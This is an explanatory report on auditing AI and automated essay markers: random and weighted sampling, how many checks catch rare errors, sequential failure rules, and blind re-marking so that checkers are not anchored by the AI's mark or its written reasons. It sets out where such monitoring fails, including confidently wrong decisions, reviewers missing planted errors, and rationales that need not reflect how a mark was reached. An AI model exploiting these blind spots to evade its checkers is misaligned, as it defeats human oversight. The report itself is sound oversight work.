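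The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers in the reading and writing tests. People scored about 28% of them: 16% were flagged for low confidence, just under 10% were drawn at random and 2% had odd features. The low-confidence share exceeded 10% because Cambium retrained the engine on the new answers, and an answer went to a person if either version of the engine gave it a low confidence value. The agency now says people score at least 25% of answers.

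The engine performed poorly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that the confidence values are useful. The flag for answers with many unfamiliar words was less useful, although unfamiliar words had seemed a reasonable concern. Comparison with human scores revealed that the engine agreed very closely with human scorers on these answers, and the agency suggested that people might not need to see them.

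Confidence routing can miss errors that an engine makes confidently. An engine that has learned to take a point off every quotation without quotation marks may show no sign of uncertainty when it does so. The confidence model was trained on past matches between engine and human scores, so it cannot be expected to detect a fault that was rare or absent in those examples. In Texas, the short answers supplied for retraining were also mainly ones on which two human scorers had agreed, so ambiguous answers, where a warning would be most useful, were scarce.

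The random tenth covers this blind spot and gives agreement rates that low-confidence answers alone could not. For short answers in that sample, the engine's score matched the human score 87% of the time, averaged over the questions, while two people matched each other 85% of the time.

However, some essays seem to have had no chance of reaching a person. The engine automatically gave zero to about one essay in ten, mostly because the essay had eight words or fewer or because at least 80% of it matched the passage or the question. The random sample apparently left these essays out, since it took 8.5% of third-grade essays, a tenth of what remained after the automatic zeros. Most of the zeros are probably right, but the sample would not show whether the copying rule wrongly gave zero to essays that quoted at length.

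A later dispute shows that a sample can prove little when one party picks it. The Dallas school district asked for human re-scores of thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. In an official opinion, Brister found this unpersuasive because re-scoring can show whether a person and the engine agreed but not necessarily which was right.

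A district has an incentive to request re-scores where it expects gains, so the one-third figure cannot be applied to the rest of the state. In the state's random sample from spring 2024, the engine was not generally harsher than human scorers. Its average scores on short answers were mostly equal to the human ones or slightly higher, and its averages on essays were sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

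### Weighting by inclusion probability

An operator can check suspicious decisions more often and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as every decision has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, called its inclusion probability. Suppose an AI evaluator makes 800 decisions with high confidence and 200 with low confidence. People check a random 5% of the high-confidence decisions and a random 50% of the low-confidence ones, and for simplicity their verdicts are always right.

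| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 800 | 200 |
| Inclusion probability | 5% | 50% |
| Decisions checked | 40 | 100 |
| Errors found | 2 | 30 |
| Decisions each one stands for | 20 | 2 |
| Estimated errors | 40 | 60 |

The checkers found 32 errors in 140 decisions, or 23%, but this badly overstates the overall error rate because most of the checks went to low-confidence decisions, where errors were more common. Each error should therefore count as one divided by the probability that its decision was checked. The 2 high-confidence errors count as 1/0.05 = 20 each, and the 30 low-confidence errors count as 1/0.5 = 2 each. The estimate is then 2 × 20 + 30 × 2 = 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, or 10%.

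This method is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average over repeated draws. A wrong decision in the high-confidence group has a one-in-twenty chance of selection and counts as 20 when selected, so it adds one to the estimate on average. A wrong decision in the low-confidence group also adds one on average, because it has a one-in-two chance and counts as two. If nobody checked the high-confidence group, its errors would have no chance of selection, and no weight could make up for that. Having people check only the 200 low-confidence decisions would correct about 60 errors and leave about 40 undetected in the high-confidence group.

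An unbiased estimate can still be a rough one. In this example, one more error among the 40 high-confidence checks would raise the estimated error rate by two percentage points. If the true error rates are 5% and 30%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. A plain random sample of 140 would do slightly better, at 2.4 points, but would find only about 14 errors. Checking 92 high-confidence and 48 low-confidence decisions would bring the standard deviation down to 2.1 points and find about 19. The 5% and 50% rates are therefore a good choice for someone who mainly wants to correct errors, and a rather poor one for someone who mainly wants to measure them. (How likely a sample of a given size is to catch a rare fault is a separate calculation.)

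### Using the AI's scores as well

The weighted count does not use the AI's scores for unchecked work. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses them to estimate the average rating that people would have given to all the work. In this two-stage design, the AI rates everything and people rate a random subsample, where each item's probability of selection is known.

The calculation starts from the AI's average and corrects it. In its simplest form, the estimate is

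(1/N) × [sum of all N AI ratings + sum over checked items of (human rating − AI rating) ÷ inclusion probability].

If the AI's marks for 1,000 essays average 11.4, and the weighted differences show that people would give 0.6 less on average, the estimated average human mark is 10.8. A bad AI marker makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the operator set each essay's chance of being checked and knows it exactly.

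A good AI marker reduces the number of human ratings a study needs. Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without AI, and the AI's ratings account for 70% of the variation in the human ones. With AI ratings for 2,000 items, 65 human ratings give the same precision. Adding more AI ratings helps less and less, and the study would always need at least 60 human ratings, which is 30% of the original 200.

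Kim also lets the checking rate differ between groups. This makes sense because an AI may be reliable on one aspect of an answer and useless on another. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on 21 aspects of empathic communication, in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kim's example has two groups of 500 items. The AI accounts for 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 30% in the other. The most efficient design checks 6.5% of the first group and 12.1% of the second, 94 items in all, and is as precise as 200 human ratings. Checking 30% and 9% instead gives the same precision but takes 195 items, nearly as many as the 200 human ratings.

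However, using different rates for the two groups has only a modest benefit. Under Kim's formula, checking both groups at a single rate of about 10% would take 101 items instead of 94. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, and it requires an AI whose performance is very uneven. An operator who doesn't know much about where the AI is weak therefore loses little by checking everything at the same rate.

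The design has two other limits. It treats human ratings as correct, and it needs a pilot study to estimate how well the AI predicts them. If that estimate is too high, the operator will check too few items.

### Choosing the next check from the last ones

Adaptive sampling uses the results of earlier checks to pick later ones. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an AI judge that decides which of two answers is better. Its system estimates the probability that a person would agree with each of the judge's decisions. It then ranks the unchecked decisions, favouring those where this probability is near one half, those likely to be informative and those unlike anything already checked. People review the top of the list, the system updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the system reverses decisions it estimates people would probably reject, including ones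 nobody checked.

GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, agreed with the human preference on 63.9% of 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human checks, while four standard methods, each using 590 human labels, all finished below 63.9%. The gain was far larger for a weaker judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, whose agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 checks, although this result varied by almost ten points between runs.

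The choice of cases explains only a little of this. In a test with another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full system gained 3.3 percentage points, and it still gained 2.8 when Zhang and colleagues had it choose cases at random. Most of the benefit came from the system applying what it learned from checked decisions to similar unchecked ones.

Random selection also lets an operator estimate the judge's error rate, an advantage this comparison leaves out. AURA always sends the top-ranked cases to people, so the decisions it checks have no known inclusion probabilities, and nobody can weight them to estimate that rate. An operator with 150 checks could draw 50 at random before the adaptive rounds begin, use only those 50 to estimate the error rate, and let AURA choose the other 100.

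## How many decisions to check, and when to fail the marker

If people check 150 randomly chosen essays and find nothing wrong, they know roughly how generous the AI marker's grades are on average, but very little about its rare mistakes. The number of checks needed therefore depends on what the operator wants to rule out. The operator also needs to decide in advance how bad the results must be to fail the marker.

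### The chance of finding a rare error

Suppose a proportion p of decisions are wrong and people check n decisions at random. Each checked decision is correct with probability 1 − p, so all n are correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one wrong decision is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.2% of decisions are wrong, 300 checks will find one only 45% of the time. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 1,500 checks. (In a batch of only 10,000 decisions, about 1,390 are enough, because nobody draws the same decision twice.)

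A 95% chance of finding at least one error takes about 3/p checks, where p is the error rate. If 300 checks turn up no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%, because a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. That is weak assurance for an evaluator that makes a million decisions, since a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 errors.

Large errors can be rare. In 2015 examiners gave about 2.19 million marks to the physics seeds collected by Rhead and colleagues, who found that 1,274 of those marks, or about one in 1,700, were three or more marks away from the definitive mark. A random check of 300 of the marks would have a 16% chance of including even one such error.

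The formula assumes that checkers recognise every error they meet. If they notice only six in ten, 1,500 checks become 2,500.

### Estimating the average error

Measuring how generous a marker is on average usually takes far fewer checks. Let σ be the standard deviation of the differences between the marker's marks and the reference marks. The average of n differences then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and 95% of the time it falls within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the true average. For a margin of error of δ marks, the number of checks is

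n = (1.96σ/δ)².

With σ of 3 marks and a margin δ of 0.5, the formula gives 139 checks. Halving the margin to 0.25 raises the number to 554. The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so 139 checks are as informative about a million essays as about 10,000.

Exam boards have managed with smaller samples because they were looking for larger errors. In 2005 an assistant examiner at AQA usually marked 300 to 400 scripts. A senior examiner re-marked ten that the assistant had chosen at the start, and 15 more about halfway through. If the assistant's mark for any of the 15 was outside tolerance, or the marks were consistently generous or severe, the senior examiner re-marked another ten.

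Al-Bayatti and Jones (2005), in *The effect of sample size on increased precision in detecting errant marking*, tested whether such samples were big enough. They used 98 scripts from a national English test for 14-year-olds, marked out of 30. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of two marks, a senior examiner would have to re-mark 21 scripts marked by a graduate, 15 by a teacher or 13 by an experienced marker. For a difference of five marks, four or five scripts were enough. The study had only one marker of each kind, so it is weak evidence that experienced markers need fewer checks.

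These numbers of scripts are also too low to detect a generous marker. Al-Bayatti and Jones ignored whether each mark was too high or too low, and tested whether the average size of the differences was above zero, as it would be for almost any human marker. Differences vary more when they keep their plus and minus signs. For the experienced marker, the study's figures imply a standard deviation of up to 4.2 marks instead of 2.7, so it would take roughly twice as many scripts to show that this marker was two marks too generous.

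### Simulating the checks on AQA's examiners

Pinot de Moira (2013), in *Identifying Errant Markers*, simulated two checking systems using records from AQA. One set of records was based on live seeding of a 2008 GCSE religious studies paper with 21 questions and 83 marks. The other came from a study in which examiners re-marked a 2006 GCSE English paper, with two essays worth 27 marks each, after live marking had ended. For each question, the simulation drew errors at random from the records to create 1,000 candidates for each of 100 simulated markers.

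Without any checks, nearly 80% of the religious studies candidates got a total that differed from the senior examiner's by no more than 4% of the paper's marks, compared with only about 40% in English. English totals were closer to the senior examiner's when different people marked the two essays, because one marker's harshness no longer affected the whole paper. The benefit should be greater on papers with more questions. However, some questions depend on each other, so a single marker needs to see the answers to all of them.

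The detection tests used the first English essay, with 500 answers for each marker. Pinot de Moira varied three settings: the tolerance, how many marks outside it made a marker fail, and the share of answers checked. Seeding compared each mark with the senior examiner's, and peer second marking compared it with another ordinary examiner's. The table gives the percentage of markers who failed.

| Tolerance (marks) | Failures allowed before action | Seeding, 10% checked | Seeding, 5% | Seeding, 1% | Peers, 10% checked | Peers, 5% | Peers, 1% |
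|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Act on the 1st | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| 6 | Act on the 1st | 100 | 91 | 18 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| 6 | Act on the 3rd | 73 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 94 | 2 |
| 6 | Act on the 5th | 28 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 8 | Act on the 1st | 57 | 22 | 1 | 100 | 96 | 39 |
| 8 | Act on the 3rd | 4 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 42 | 0 |

With 10% of answers checked, a tolerance of six marks and action taken on the third failure, seeding caught 73% of errant markers and peer second marking caught almost all of them. With half as many checks, seeding caught 15%.

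Peer marking catches more because the difference between two ordinary examiners' marks includes both examiners' errors. One might therefore allow peer marking twice the tolerance of seeding, but then seeding catches more. With 1% checked and action taken on the first failure, peer marking with a tolerance of eight catches 39%, while seeding with a tolerance of four catches 70%.

Doubling the tolerance overcorrects, though. If two examiners' errors are independent and equally spread, the standard deviation of their difference is √2, or about 1.4, times that of one examiner's errors, so a seeding tolerance of six corresponds to a peer tolerance of about 8.5. In the table, peers with a tolerance of eight catch 86%, not far from seeding's 73% with a tolerance of six. Much of the apparent difference between the methods therefore comes from the tolerance.

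Peer marking also makes more work. With a tolerance of six marks, 20% of answers failed when compared with a peer's mark, and 7% failed when compared with the senior examiner's. Three-quarters of the marks that failed the peer comparison were within six of the senior examiner's mark, but in practice someone senior would have had to check them to find that out.

Here, "errant" means only that a marker failed the rule. The simulated markers' errors all came from the same distribution, so no marker was really better or worse than the others, and the simulation can't show how well any of these rules separates good markers from bad ones. The 73% is how often the rule would stop a typical marker from the study, which is a false alarm rate if that marker was good enough.

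Its other conclusion is more secure. Checking a sample identifies markers who need attention but barely improves the marks. Pinot de Moira first tried an unrealistically thorough check, in which a senior examiner checked every answer and replaced every mark outside tolerance. English marks improved greatly, but only because more than half of them were now the senior examiner's own. Religious studies marks hardly changed. In practice a board checks only a small share of answers, so any wider improvement has to come from what it does next, such as retraining the marker.

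### Where tolerances come from

The tolerances that boards use seem to have little theory behind them. Pinot de Moira found no statistical justification for them in the research literature. For coursework, boards set the tolerance at 6% of the available marks, and Tisi and colleagues found no study of whether this was reasonable.

On written papers, AQA allowed no difference on questions worth up to three marks, a one-mark difference on questions worth four to six, and a two-mark difference on questions worth more. Two marks is a sensible limit for an eight-mark question but very strict for a 27-mark essay, which is why the senior examiner replaced so many English marks in the simulation.

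OCR usually set the tolerance as a percentage of the paper's total marks. It added up an examiner's differences from the definitive marks on all the questions in a script, ignoring plus and minus signs, and flagged the script if the sum exceeded the tolerance. Dhawan and Bramley (2013), in *Estimation of inter-rater reliability*, compared pairs of OCR exam papers from June 2011. Each pair had one paper with short questions and one with longer answers. In the three pairs of 60-mark papers, the tolerance was three marks for the short-question paper and four for the longer-answer paper.

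However, the standard deviation of examiners' differences from the definitive marks was 3.5 to 3.8 marks on the longer papers, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 on the short ones. A tolerance of four marks was only slightly more than one standard deviation on the long papers, which helps explain why many essay markers were outside it on average while all the markers of short questions were inside. Dhawan and Bramley suggested a somewhat higher tolerance for the long papers and asked for a rationale for setting tolerances at all.

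Practical pressures can also change how much error is tolerated. In 2007 markers of England's national maths tests for 14-year-olds could continue if their marks on ten sample scripts were within 20 of the supervisor's, out of 1,500. Tes' *Examiners allowed 8 times the mistakes* (2008) reported that in 2008 markers took an on-screen test with six scripts and could differ by 90 marks out of 900, which raised the limit from 1.3% to 10%. The National Assessment Agency, which oversaw the marking, replied that the new test was only meant to remove the very worst markers and that later checks were closer to the previous year's standard. This defence is reasonable if the later checks happen.

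In their 2018 update, Ofqual researchers Rhead and colleagues wrote that a threshold for acceptable marking consistency should take into account how many papers it would flag and whether the public would accept it.

A better starting point for an AI marker's tolerance is the spread of competent human marks. If these vary around the reference with a standard deviation of two marks, a tolerance of four will flag about 5% of them. If the reference is itself one person's mark and equally noisy, the same tolerance will flag about 16%. The operator then knows how many flagged marks to expect from an AI that marks as well as competent humans, and can set the threshold for failing it above that number.

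A tolerance used to judge the marker need not apply to the candidate's mark. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) compared ways of reviewing marks and found that imposing a tolerance introduced error, probably because it suppressed the reviewer's expert judgement.

### False alarms and missed markers

A stricter rule fails more of the poor markers but also more of the good ones. The table below covers a board with 450 good markers, who give 2% of answers a mark outside tolerance, and 50 poor ones, who do so for 10%. The figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of out-of-tolerance marks in a random sample.

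| Rule | Good markers who fail | Poor markers who fail | Good markers stopped (of 450) | Poor markers missed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 checks, fail on the 1st | 64% | 99% | 286 | 0 |
| 50 checks, fail on the 3rd | 8% | 89% | 35 | 6 |
| 50 checks, fail on the 5th | 0.3% | 57% | 1 | 22 |
| 100 checks, fail on the 5th | 5% | 98% | 23 | 1 |

Failing a marker on the first bad mark catches nearly every poor marker but also stops most of the good ones. Even with the second rule, 35 of the 79 markers the board stops are good. Doubling the checks reduces both kinds of mistake but doubles the cost.

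AQA later tried a method designed to raise few false alarms (Bimpeh, in AQA's *Inside assessment*, 2019). It uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average. The limit holds for a sample of any fixed size, whereas many standard tests are only approximately right in small samples. On questions worth four to seven marks, with a tolerance of one mark, an examiner would need to mark 19 to 57 seeds for 80% assurance of detecting marking error, and 42 to 130 for 99%.

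The method flags markers too rarely to be much use with 20 seeds. Bimpeh applied it to ten markers on six questions, with about 20 seeds per marker on each question, and flagged nobody. Yet one marker had been wrong on 9 of 26 seeds for a two-mark question with no tolerance. A marker who was usually wrong on one seed in ten would do that badly less than once in a thousand times. AQA acknowledged that 12 of the 60 cases had too few seeds to reach even 80% assurance.

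AQA considers the samples needed for 95% or 99% assurance impossibly large for a human examiner. An AI marker could mark 130 seeds in minutes, so the supply of suitable seeds limits the sample size instead.

### Checking the results as they come in

Boards watch their markers throughout the marking period because a marker's accuracy can change. Tisi and colleagues describe a study of an American English literature exam in 2002 in which most markers were stable but some became more or less accurate as marking went on. An AI marker doesn't get tired, but its accuracy can change when the developer updates the model or when a new kind of answer arrives.

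Repeating a test as data accumulate makes it more likely that a good marker will fail. Suppose an operator tests whether the AI's average error is zero, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, and repeats it on all the data so far after every 100 checks. After ten tests, an unbiased marker has about a 19% chance of having failed at least once. With enough tests, even an unbiased marker will eventually fail. The limit in AQA's method also assumes a fixed sample size, so the board could not reapply it after every seed and keep the same assurance.

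Sequential tests solve this problem by setting a stricter standard that accounts for repeated looks at the results. Abraham Wald developed the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a poor marker than a good one.

In the table, the good marker has 2% of marks outside tolerance and the poor marker has 10%. The score starts at 1. A mark outside tolerance is five times as likely from the poor marker (10% against 2%), so each one multiplies the score by 5. An acceptable mark is slightly less likely from the poor marker (90% against 98%), so each one multiplies the score by 0.92.

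The operator fails the marker if the score ever reaches 20. A good marker's score has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching 20, however long the checks continue and however often anyone looks at it. A marker fails with two bad marks in the first four checks, three in the first 24 or four in the first 44. The operator can therefore fail a very poor marker quickly, without waiting to finish a sample of 50 or 100.

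The simplest form of this test is slow to detect a marker that gets worse later. After 200 acceptable marks, the score is so low that it would take about a dozen bad marks in a row to raise it to 20, the limit for failing the marker. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that earlier good marks don't delay the detection of a recent decline. With these resets, however, even a good marker will eventually fail. Raising the limit from 20 to 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 checks between false alarms, and the marker then fails after, for example, five bad marks within 18 checks.

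All of this assumes that people choose the checks at random and that the chance of a bad mark stays constant, apart from the change the operator is looking for. If 20 essays on the same unusual topic arrive together, their errors may cluster, which would raise the false alarm rate above the calculated one.

### One evaluator and a million decisions

A board with 500 examiners has 500 averages to estimate, which would take 69,500 checks at 139 per examiner. An operator with one AI evaluator needs 139 checks for the same precision, even if the evaluator makes a million decisions. If the operator checks 1% of the million, the margin of error on the average falls to about 0.06 marks.

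Those 10,000 checks are much less reliable for finding rare failures. If the evaluator makes a serious error once in 10,000 decisions, the checks have a 63% chance of including at least one such error. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 checks, or 1,500 hours at three minutes each. If the error occurs once in 100,000 decisions, the 10,000 checks will probably miss it, though the evaluator will have made it about ten times in all.

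A precise estimate of the average error can also miss large errors on a small share of answers. The examiner described earlier, who took three marks off one answer in ten, had an average error of only −0.3 marks, which 139 checks would probably not reveal. An operator who wants a margin of half a mark for each of ten kinds of answer needs about 139 checks per kind, or 1,390 in total.

Failing an AI evaluator also disrupts more work than failing one human examiner. A board that stops one examiner in 500 can give the work to the others, but an operator who stops the only evaluator halts all the marking, and perhaps a training run that depends on the scores. A false alarm therefore does a lot of harm, and the operator has a strong reason to explain away a real fault.

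One way to manage this is to follow a failed first check with more checks instead of a shutdown. Suppose people check 50 decisions and, if three or more are outside tolerance, check a fresh 100 and fail the evaluator if five or more of those are outside tolerance. At the error rates in the table, an evaluator as good as the good markers would fail only 0.4% of the time, compared with 8% on the first sample alone. One as bad as the poor markers would still fail 87% of the time. The operator can hold back results during the second round, and should have a replacement ready, such as an earlier version of the model or a team of human markers.

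Counting failures treats every mark outside tolerance alike, which suits essay marking better than some other work AI evaluators do. If an evaluator approves a dangerous drug dose in a chatbot's medical advice, people should investigate without waiting for two more failures. They also have to check more answers of the same kind, because one error doesn't show how often the evaluator makes it.

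## What the human checker should see

The sample sizes worked out so far depend on the checker's mark being an independent opinion of the work. In English coursework it isn't, because the moderator sees the teacher's mark, and usually the teacher's comments, before deciding whether the mark is right. Re-marking with the first mark in view is called sighted re-marking. In blind re-marking, the second marker sees only the work and the mark scheme. Anyone checking an AI marker can use either method, since software can show or hide the AI's mark and its written reasons.

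### How moderators use the teacher's mark

In *An exploratory investigation into how moderators of non-examined assessments make their judgements*, a study for Ofqual, Cuff (2017) studied ten moderators from four exam boards. All had at least five years' experience. Each moderated real coursework alone for about two hours, then went through the same scripts again, saying aloud what they had been thinking.

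In Cuff's model, the moderator goes through five steps for each script. They form expectations from the centre's paperwork, then get a first impression from surface features such as the title, length and spelling. Next, they read the work and compare it with the mark scheme. They then choose a mark and test it against other scripts and the teacher's mark. The mark stays provisional until they have read the whole sample.

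All ten moderators knew the teacher's total mark before they started reading. A high mark led them to look for the qualities that the mark scheme lists for top work. They also expected the next script to be better or worse than the last, based on the order of the teacher's marks. Some admitted that a school's reputation affected their expectations, while two of the more senior moderators tried to have none.

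The teacher's mark influenced moderators again when they decided on a final mark. "The teacher's right, unless I can find a reason why the teacher's wrong," one moderator said. This moderator had given one piece 13, saw that the teacher had given it 8, looked again and moved to a mark within tolerance. Another wanted to lower a 35 to 31 but settled on 33 to avoid changing the teacher's rank order.

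Moderators tended to decide quickly when they agreed with the teacher and to go back to the script when they disagreed by more than the tolerance. Rechecking only after such a disagreement corrects some mistaken disagreements but no mistaken agreements.

This also weakens the evidence from OCR's data that teachers rank their candidates well. If moderators try to preserve the teacher's order, their marks will correlate highly with the teacher's whether or not that order is right.

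Cuff did not measure how much any of this changed the marks, and a similar study by Crisp found no evidence of bias. Experiments that hide the first mark give a better idea of how large the effect is.

### How far the first mark pulls the second

In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (Murphy, 1979), two senior examiners re-marked the same 200 scripts. Half still carried the first examiner's marks and comments, and half were clean copies. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) reports that the correlations between the different examiners' marks were around 0.95 with the first marks visible and about 0.85 without them.

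Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, measured the effect in marks. The study used 200 GCSE scripts in Classical Greek, marked out of 60, and 200 in English, marked out of 40. In each subject, two assistant examiners shared the scripts and marked them blind. Two senior or experienced examiners also marked every script. For each script, one of them worked blind while the other saw the original marks and comments.

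| Compared with the original mark | Assistants, blind | Seniors, blind | Seniors, sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek: average difference (marks) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Greek: exactly the same mark | 16% | 17% | 50% |
| English: average difference (marks) | 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| English: exactly the same mark | 8% | 3% | 36% |

When the seniors could see the original mark, their own marks differed from it by about two-thirds less on average in both subjects. Seeing the mark also hid a disagreement about the standard. In English, the two seniors gave an average of 3.2 marks more than the original examiners when they marked blind, but only about 0.7 more when they could see the original marks.

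Not every study has found that seeing the first examiner's marks and comments influences the second. In 1984 Wilmut compared clean scripts with scripts that still had their marks and comments, and found no difference in examiners' decisions. In 1996 Newton removed the marks from GCSE maths scripts but left the comments on some of them, and the comments had no significant effect. The marks therefore seem to matter more than the comments. But when the Welsh exam board WJEC had senior examiners check GCSE ICT (information and communication technology) scripts blind in a pilot, their marks differed from the assistant examiners' more than in earlier years, even though the mark scheme was fairly objective.

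A pull as strong as the one Vidal Rodeiro found would ruin a check on an AI marker. Suppose the AI is three marks too generous on average, and its differences from independent checkers have a standard deviation of three marks. If seeing the AI's mark closes two-thirds of every gap, the AI will look only one mark too generous, and the standard deviation will also fall to one. The usual formula will then give 16 checks instead of 139 for a margin of half a mark. The check will look more precise, but it will miss two-thirds of the error, however many checks are added.

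### Is a sighted mark a worse mark?

In 1994, Massey and Foulkes defended sighted re-marking, in which the second examiner knows the first mark and perhaps the reasons for it. They argued that this examiner has more information and may use it to reach a fairer mark, a view that gives independence no value in itself.

Vidal Rodeiro's English scripts allow a rough test of this, because the assistants' blind marks provide a third opinion. The seniors' marks correlated with the assistants' marks at 0.74 when the seniors could see the original mark and 0.68 when they could not, so seeing it did help. But averaging the original marks with the seniors' blind marks, after putting both on the same scale, would give a correlation of about 0.75 with the assistants' marks. Two independent marks are therefore at least as informative as one sighted mark, and they also show how much the examiners disagreed.

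Massey and Foulkes make a good case for sighted marking when the aim is to give one candidate a fair mark. But sighted marking hides disagreement between the markers, and anyone who wants to know how accurate the first marker is needs to see that disagreement.

### Why English boards check only a sample

The fullest way to get independent opinions is double marking, in which two examiners mark every script separately and the board combines their marks. English boards used to do this for some subjects. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) reports that six of 18 examinations in a survey from the late 1970s had more than one marker for English compositions.

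Early research favoured double marking. In a 1966 study of biology essays, individual teachers' marks correlated at 0.64 on average, and the averaged marks of pairs of teachers correlated at 0.84. But Ofqual's 2014 review found only small gains in more recent studies, including one by Black that used more than 500,000 marks on OCR's seeds. The review suggests that changes to the exams themselves may explain the difference.

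The costs had also grown. Brooks puts the number of scripts at about 2.5 million in the 1970s and about 24 million by 2004, when boards were already struggling to find enough examiners to mark everything once. Ofqual pointed out that all the boards recruit from the same pool and that examiners' pay is one of their largest costs. Doubling the workforce would also bring in many inexperienced examiners at once. Ofqual concluded that better questions and mark schemes would improve reliability for much less money, and the boards kept checking samples.

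These arguments against marking everything twice don't apply to hiding the first mark from the people who check a sample, because hiding it needs no extra examiners.

### Reviewers who have seen an AI's score

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a wrong score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the score was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too generous. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers randomly attributed the score to a colleague or to an AI, and the teachers then gave their own score.

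When the score was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.4 marks from the fair score on average if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. Using a regression, Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.3 marks, or 22%, though the plain averages differ by only about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Teachers corrected harsh scores less when they thought an AI had given them, even though they rated the AI less favourably than the colleague.

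Every teacher saw a suggested score, so the experiment cannot show how much better they would have done without one. A registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, was designed to include that comparison by assigning teachers to see no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with a short rationale.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested reviewers who made their own judgments before seeing an AI's. Twelve experts watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some AI scores with false ones that were at least two points off. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

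The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, where a catch means rating their agreement with the AI's score 1 or 2 out of 5. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They also rejected 10% of the AI's sound scores. If checkers of an AI marker did no better, they would need more than twice as many checks to find a rare error as checkers who noticed every error.

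The AI also helped the experts on scores that the researchers had not altered, where their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw its assessment. In a biology video, the AI flagged that the narrator had put DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, which all 12 experts had missed. But no group scored the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the experts' blind scores as the reference, the improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

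Other professionals rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Giving the radiologists more information about the case did help. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a small school pilot in the Puget Sound region of the United States, where teachers questioned the AI's scores and did not treat them as final. But these teachers had volunteered, and people who doubt an AI's scores in general may still miss a wrong one.

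It is therefore hard to predict whether a particular group of checkers will trust an AI too much or too little. Blind marking prevents this trust from affecting a checker's first mark, and planted errors can measure it once the checker has seen the AI's mark.

### What an AI's written reasons can show

The reasons an AI gives for a mark may not describe how it reached that mark, so showing them to checkers is not necessarily safer than showing the mark alone. A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing likely text. If it gives the mark first, it can then produce reasons that fit almost any mark. If it gives the reasons first, they can influence the mark, but so can something they leave out.

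For example, an AI marker might give an extra mark for a confident tone and justify it by citing the essay's "clear line of argument". The essay may well have one, so a checker who reads the explanation will find nothing wrong. A better test is to rewrite the essay in a hesitant tone, keep the argument the same and see whether the mark drops.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which AI judges saw true, misleading or placebo labels along with the work. With a basic prompt, misleading labels hardly changed the verdicts. Under one alternative procedure, the small model Qwen2.5-7B followed them almost completely, while some other models were mostly unaffected. The influence of irrelevant cues therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

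The AI's reasons are still useful when they point to something the checker can find in the work, such as the mistake about DNA replication. The checker can confirm that mistake without assuming anything about how the AI works. But the checker should read the reasons after marking, because a fluent explanation can influence people, as a teacher's comments can. One of Cuff's moderators avoided reading the teacher's comments first for fear of being influenced by "the centre's spin on things".

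### Mark blind, then reveal

The checker should first see the question, the answer, the mark scheme and any source material, such as the passage that pupils had to discuss. The software should hide the AI's mark, reasons and confidence. It should also hide why the answer was selected, because a checker who knows that the AI had low confidence will expect a bad mark. Another easy precaution is to remove the names of candidates and schools, as Cuff suggests for moderation.

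The checker enters a mark with a brief justification, and the software locks both before it reveals the AI's mark and reasons. The checker can then propose a new mark, which the software stores separately. The operator should use the locked mark to measure the AI's accuracy and the later one to help decide the candidate's final mark. If the later mark replaced the locked one, the AI would influence the measurement of its own accuracy.

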